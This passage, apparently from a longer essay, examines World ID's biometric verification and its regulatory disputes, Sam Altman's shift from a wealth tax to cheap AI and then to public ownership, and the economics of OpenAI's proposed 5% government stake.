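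Investors still put money into World. In July 2026, the World Foundation raised $52 million from a WLD sale led by the investment firm Pantera Capital (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). The buyers accepted tokens they could not immediately resell. The money was meant to expand World ID, not to pay its members. Shared among the 12.35 million people verified by spring 2025, it would have come to about $4 each.

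### Who uses it, and for what

That count comes from Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs*. World had announced 26.1 million World IDs in April 2025, but 13.75 million holders had never been to an Orb. The verified group had grown from the 10 million reported by Biometric Update in January and equalled about 0.15% of the world's population. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) says World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up.

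World has responded by finding uses for its ID that have nothing to do with income. According to the April 2026 release, people had used World ID more than 450 million times. On Zoom, a participant can show that the face on a call matches both a fresh selfie and the picture taken at the Orb. Docusign is adding the check to document signing, and Tinder gives verified users a badge. World also opened its ID app in more than 150 countries in October 2026, although EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that full proof of personhood still requires an Orb.

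AI agents, programs that act online for their users, have given World another market. A website may want to let an agent book one ticket for its owner but block someone who runs a thousand agents. *AgentKit Unveils New Toolkit for AI Verification in Online Transactions* (Miller, 2026) reports that AgentKit, a set of developer tools in beta since March 2026, lets an agent carry proof that it acts for a unique human. World is also working with Okta, a company that manages logins for businesses, on usage limits for each person and free trials that nobody can claim twice. A universal basic compute scheme would need something close to this, so that a provider could give each person one allowance however many accounts or agents they had.

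### Paying for consent

According to The Conversation, critics say World is "essentially bribing people" to give up sensitive biometric data. The criticism is strongest in poor places, where a small payment is hard to refuse. Kenya's government suspended World's sign-ups on 2 August 2023, days after the launch, when 25 WLD was worth about $50. In May 2025 the country's High Court ruled that World had collected Kenyans' biometric data unlawfully, because it had not properly assessed the privacy risks beforehand and because consent obtained with cryptocurrency was not valid. The court ordered World to delete the data.

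In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Tools for Humanity to stop offering cryptocurrency or other rewards for iris scans, though World could still scan people without paying them. The authority reasoned that consent must be freely given and that money can sway people in need. It later rejected the company's appeal.

Blania and Altman present WLD as money that people receive "simply for being human", and their launch letter offered it only where the law allowed, so a person could have a World ID without it. This defence has some merit. Governments also ask for identification before they pay benefits, and if a project were really building a UBI, the payment would be the purpose of the scan, not a lure. The defence was stronger when UBI was still World's stated aim. But citizens have a legal right to benefits and can usually prove who they are in several ways, while World's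 users have no such right and gave a permanent biometric record for a token that has since lost nearly all its value.

### A record that people cannot change

Someone whose iris data is stolen can't replace their iris the way they could replace a password. In an analysis for the US National Defense University, INSS recommends that friendly testers regularly attack the Orbs and their supply chain, and that national or intergovernmental bodies share oversight. It also recommends that Orb networks retain no biometric data except during live verification. Taken literally, this would end the check for duplicates.

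Forrester quotes World's reply that neither World nor Tools for Humanity ever has access to the images, and that the parties running the comparison are barred "both technically and contractually" from seeing the underlying data. Splitting the storage protects against a thief who breaks into one organisation. It would fail if enough of the parties pooled their shares, and it does not protect against a compromised Orb, which photographs the eye before anything is encrypted.

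Two European regulators have acted on these questions. Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting data in March 2024, after complaints that it gave people too little information, scanned minors and did not let users withdraw their consent. The order could last three months at most. World then agreed to stay out of Spain until the end of the year or until the Bavarian regulator, which leads the EU's oversight of World, finished its inquiry. In December 2024 the Bavarian regulator decided that World must let people delete their iris data in a way that complies with EU law. World appealed, arguing that the split codes are anonymous and so are no longer personal data. In July 2025 Biometric Update reported that World had paused its German operations for an update to the Orb.

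The Bavarian case raises a basic problem for World's design. People who can have every trace of their iris erased can register again and collect a second share, but without full erasure, joining is a lifelong commitment, possibly made for $12. World could keep a record of deleted members solely to block their return, but that would mean keeping what they had asked it to delete.

### Altman on both sides

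OpenAI sells some of the technology that makes fake people cheap to create, and Altman, its chief executive, co-founded a project that sells a way to detect them. Weiss (2023), in *Sam Altman's Worldcoin token nears $350 million market cap*, pointed out on launch day that the token might make Altman even richer. In a statement to Fortune, Blania argued for the project by saying that in the age of AI, people must be able to prove they are human and keep their privacy. This explains why somebody should build such a system, but not why it should be Altman. A better defence is that other companies' models and freely downloadable ones would have created the same problem without OpenAI, and that outside organisations now run World's central check.

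The conflict of interest is mostly financial so far. But Altman would also gain power if OpenAI required a World ID for a free allowance of AI, because he would then influence both who counts as a person and what each person gets. OpenAI was not among the partners that World announced in April 2026.

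## Cheap AI for everyone, and the return to a public fund

In essays of September 2024 and June 2025, Altman relied on low prices to spread the benefits of AI and left out the tax and yearly payment he had proposed in 2021. Selling AI at a low price doesn't require the identity check that a grant of one share per person does, because people can buy it as often as they like. Altman returned to ownership in 2026, when OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund and discussed giving the US government 5% of the company.

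### Enough chips and energy

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) predicts that everyone's life could become better than anyone's is now. News coverage focused on his timetable. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away* (Morris, 2024) led with the date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Altman's essay has only a few lines on who benefits. AI runs on chips and energy, so he wants enough of both to make compute cheap. If the world builds too little, he warns, countries may fight wars over AI, and it "becomes mostly a tool for rich people".

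In 2021 Altman worried about concentrated ownership and proposed a tax to correct it. In the 2024 essay he worried about a shortage and proposed building data centres and power plants. Investors would pay for the construction and expect a return, and no one else would have to give anything up.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, from June 2025, Altman expects robots and data centres to build more of their own kind until the cost of intelligence falls close to the cost of electricity. He says an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a thousand queries would use about five cents' worth of power. AI agents that work for hours use far more, so the average query is a poor guide to what the most capable AI would cost to run.

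Altman also says in the essay that developers should first solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act reliably on what people want over the long term. They should then make superintelligence "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He calls wide access critically important because of the economic implications. He does not discuss who would own the robots and data centres.

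Altman admits that whole classes of jobs will disappear, but expects the world to grow rich so fast that "we'll be able to seriously entertain new policy ideas we never could before". He doesn't name any of these ideas, and thinks a new social contract will probably come about through gradual changes. This is a surprising retreat, because four years earlier he had published tax rates and a dollar figure. Perhaps he was acting on the low opinion of his own policy predictions that he had expressed at the GovAI seminar.

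Neither essay includes the tax, the fund, the amount or any legal right to a payment. Altman kept his prediction of falling prices and his belief that people will find new work. In 2024 he pointed out that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. In 2025 he wrote that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have "fake jobs".

The farmer comparison shows that people can find things to do, but not that the work will pay. Modern jobs pay well partly because machines still need people to work alongside them, and AI may end that. Altman makes a better argument in the same essay, that people care about other people and not much about machines. If customers keep wanting human nurses, teachers and musicians, human work will stay scarce and keep some of its value. It is unclear how many people could live on such work, and Altman does not try to say.

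### From low prices to shared wealth

One clear benefit of cheap AI is that people who cannot afford a lawyer or a private tutor could get good legal help or tutoring for almost nothing. They would gain a great deal, and it would not matter to them who owns the provider. Altman's comparison of AI with the transistor in *Three Observations* rests on this kind of gain.

Cheap AI does not necessarily give everyone a share of the wealth. Suppose a renter earns $50,000, pays $15,000 in rent and spends the rest on other things. AI then halves the price of everything except housing.

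| | Pay | Left after rent | What that buys, at the old prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $50,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Prices halve, pay holds | $50,000 | $35,000 | $70,000 |
| Prices halve, pay falls 35% | $32,500 | $17,500 | $35,000 |
| Prices halve, pay falls 50% | $25,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The renter is better off only if pay falls by less than 35%. A neighbour on the same salary who owns a home outright could lose half of it and still break even. If land rose in value, as Altman predicted in 2021, the homeowner would also gain, while any increase in rent would leave the renter worse off. Cheap AI therefore helps most people as long as wages fall more slowly than prices. If wages fall faster, the outcome depends on what people own, and ownership is very unequal. According to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of US households own roughly nine-tenths of the shares held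 by households, and the poorer half own about 1%.

Altman still expects falling prices to spread much of AI's benefit. On the a16z podcast in December 2026, he called AI "massively deflationary" and said that GDP may go down while quality of life rises a lot, according to Tom Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. This forecast exposes a problem with his earlier plan. The American Equity Fund would have charged its full rates only after GDP had grown by 50%. If AI made measured GDP fall, the full rates might never apply, however rich the owners of AI became. A revived version would need a different trigger, such as the total value of companies.

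He also conceded on the podcast that material abundance is not enough. In 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese transcript, he says the AI industry is implicitly offering the public abundance in exchange for their freedom and their say in the future. He compared this to life as a happy pet, and called it both bad communication and the wrong direction for AI. He made a similar point to Theo Von in 2025 about people who merely receive a dividend. But customers who pay very little for AI have no more say in it than people living on a dividend.

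### A forecast or a sales pitch

Reporters and commentators noticed that Altman was raising money when he published *The Intelligence Age*. heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* remarked that he gave no specific reason for the timing. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wondered whether Altman wanted to help close OpenAI's funding round or soften the backlash against a start-up raising more than $6 billion. He described the essay as a plea wrapped in grandiose and vague promises. The artist Ben Grosser (2024) made the same point with a redacted print of the essay, which left only a few words, such as "more" and "scale", and the line about rich people.

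Axios and Fast Company raised questions about how the gains would be distributed and about closed models, which outsiders cannot download and run. A company that controls access to a model also controls its price, though competition and open models limit that power. When the a16z hosts asked Altman whether open source could counter the concentration of power, he called it one part of the answer. According to 凤凰网, he thought who gets compute and access to models mattered more.

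*The Gentle Singularity* drew a different complaint. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed much of it but thought Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who advocates faster growth, was partly in favour. The sympathetic case is reasonable, since past technologies raised living standards mainly by making things cheaper, and a society has more to redistribute after growth than before it. But I worry that a richer society may still choose not to redistribute, and that people who have lost their earning power may also have lost much of their influence over that choice.

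The charge that the essays serve OpenAI's need for capital has become stronger since 2024 because the sums are much larger. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, puts the company's commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion. A company whose commitments so far exceed its revenue needs investors and governments to believe that building more infrastructure is a public good.

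Altman could still be right about the compute shortage even though he profits from saying so. A shortage does limit who can use AI, as when GPT-4 cost too much to offer to free users. In August 2026 Altman told the podcaster David Senra that OpenAI had given up good products to concentrate its scarce compute and staff on what mattered most. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, lists the Sora video tool and the Atlas browser among those products.

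The same example also shows the limits of his argument. When compute was scarce, OpenAI chose to put general-purpose AI and scientific discovery ahead of a video tool for consumers, which may well have been right. More compute would make such choices easier, but it would not give the public any part in them, and a company with $665 billion of bills to pay has good reason to serve the customers who pay most. More infrastructure is probably necessary for wide access, but it does not guarantee that access or spread ownership.

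### Back to ownership

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas that included a Public Wealth Fund. The fund would invest in the growth that AI brings and could pay the returns to citizens. Unlike the 2021 plan, which estimated payments of $13,500, the proposal gives no tax rates or payment amount. OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", invited comments, and offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and stopped taking new ones.

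That same month Altman told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, that he believed less in a universal basic income than he once had. He preferred collective ownership, either of equities, as he had proposed in 2021, or of compute, his 2024 idea. A share of compute, however, may carry no claim on profits.

The proposal soon had political support. On 5 June, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, describes his aim as making the American people rich. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Anthropic was staying out.

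In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gives a range of 1% to 5% and says OpenAI had been discussing the plan with White House officials for over a year, so the talks began before the April document. Under Altman's idea, other leading AI companies would each give 5% too, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). It is unclear what has happened in the talks since July.

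### Five per cent once, or 2.5% every year

Investors valued OpenAI at a reported $852 billion earlier in 2026, so a 5% stake was worth about $43 billion, or $170 for each of 250 million adults. The stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or $250 each, at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in November. The table compares this gift with what OpenAI alone would have owed under the full rate of the 2021 tax.

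| | 2021 tax, applied to OpenAI | 5% gift |
|---|---|---|
| Shares handed over | 2.5% every year | 5% once |
| Value at $1.25 trillion | $31 billion a year | $62.5 billion |
| Per adult | $125 a year | $250 once |
| Part of the company transferred after ten years | about 22% | 5% or less |
| Other contributors | all large companies, and landowners | companies that agree |

The 22% comes from compounding. If a company issues new shares equal to 2.5% of the existing ones each year, the original owners hold 1/1.025¹⁰, or 78%, after ten years. The gift would match about two years of the tax. The public's stake would then shrink whenever OpenAI sold new shares to raise money, unless the agreement protected it.

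People might not receive even the $250, because a permanent fund keeps its assets and pays out only part of the return. If the fund paid out 4% of its value a year, the OpenAI stake would pay each adult $10 a year. If Anthropic changed its mind and gave 5% of its shares, at the $1.5 trillion valuation it hopes to reach when it goes public, the two stakes together would pay $22. To pay each adult $13,500 a year at the same rate, the fund would need about $84 trillion, well above the $50 trillion at which Altman valued all US companies in 2021.

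The best argument for taking shares early is that they could grow in value. Between the two valuations, a 5% stake gained about $20 billion on paper within the year. Even if OpenAI became ten times as valuable, the stake would yield only about $100 per adult a year. A gift of this size could establish the principle of public ownership but could not replace anyone's wages.

### The bargain

Defenders can point out that a gift needs no new tax and no constitutional amendment, so it could happen much sooner than the 2021 plan. It would use no taxpayers' money. It would also give the public a reason to want AI companies to do well, which was Altman's argument for shares over a profits tax.

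The gift is quick because it is voluntary, but this is also its main weakness. A company that makes a gift, unlike one that pays a tax, may expect something in return. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) noted that OpenAI was discussing the gift while AI firms faced scrutiny in Washington over the misuse of their models. Critics see the gift as an exchange for political favour. Nobody has shown that OpenAI asked for any, but a voluntary scheme gives companies a chance to ask, and it lets others keep all their shares by declining.

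Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the related problem that the government would own part of a company it regulates. The money alone seems unlikely to corrupt anyone. If a safety rule cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the government's stake would lose $6.25 billion, less than a thousandth of annual federal spending. Political pressure could be stronger, particularly if the fund sent voters a yearly payment and OpenAI could blame a regulator when the payment shrank.

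Other critics called the April proposals a cover for weak regulation. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That counts against the charge, though OpenAI would help design those limits and has not yet settled the details with other companies.

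The public could also lose money. Shares that cost taxpayers nothing carry little direct risk, because taxpayers lose no money if the shares fall to zero. The larger risk is that a government with a stake in OpenAI would feel obliged to rescue it if revenue failed to cover those $665 billion of commitments. A fund that bought further AI investments with public money could also lose that money directly.

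### Limits ahead of early access

In an a16z podcast episode released on 6 December 2026, the hosts asked Altman about a proposal from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It would require AI companies to give the public access to a new model before using it for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. The proposal is partly about distribution, because if companies keep their best models for their own research, the public's cheap AI will always be an older version, and the gap may widen as research speeds up.

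Altman sympathised with the aim but was unsure that the method would work. He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go. In the exchange that Tom Sanders quotes, he said those limits seemed "more important to me than just saying that everybody gets to use the models" first. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman called his support for a cap a regretful conclusion for a natural accelerationist.

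He was comparing limits with early access, and did not rank them against public ownership. The order also matches *The Gentle Singularity*, which puts alignment first and wide access second, but his willingness to hold AI back to get the order right is new. One version under discussion would cap a model's perplexity score, a measure of how well it predicts text, and tie the cap to safety tests and to the gap between AI and human ability. Such a cap could make access more equal by giving cheaper models time to catch up with the best. It could also reduce the leading companies' profits, and therefore the value of a 5% stake.
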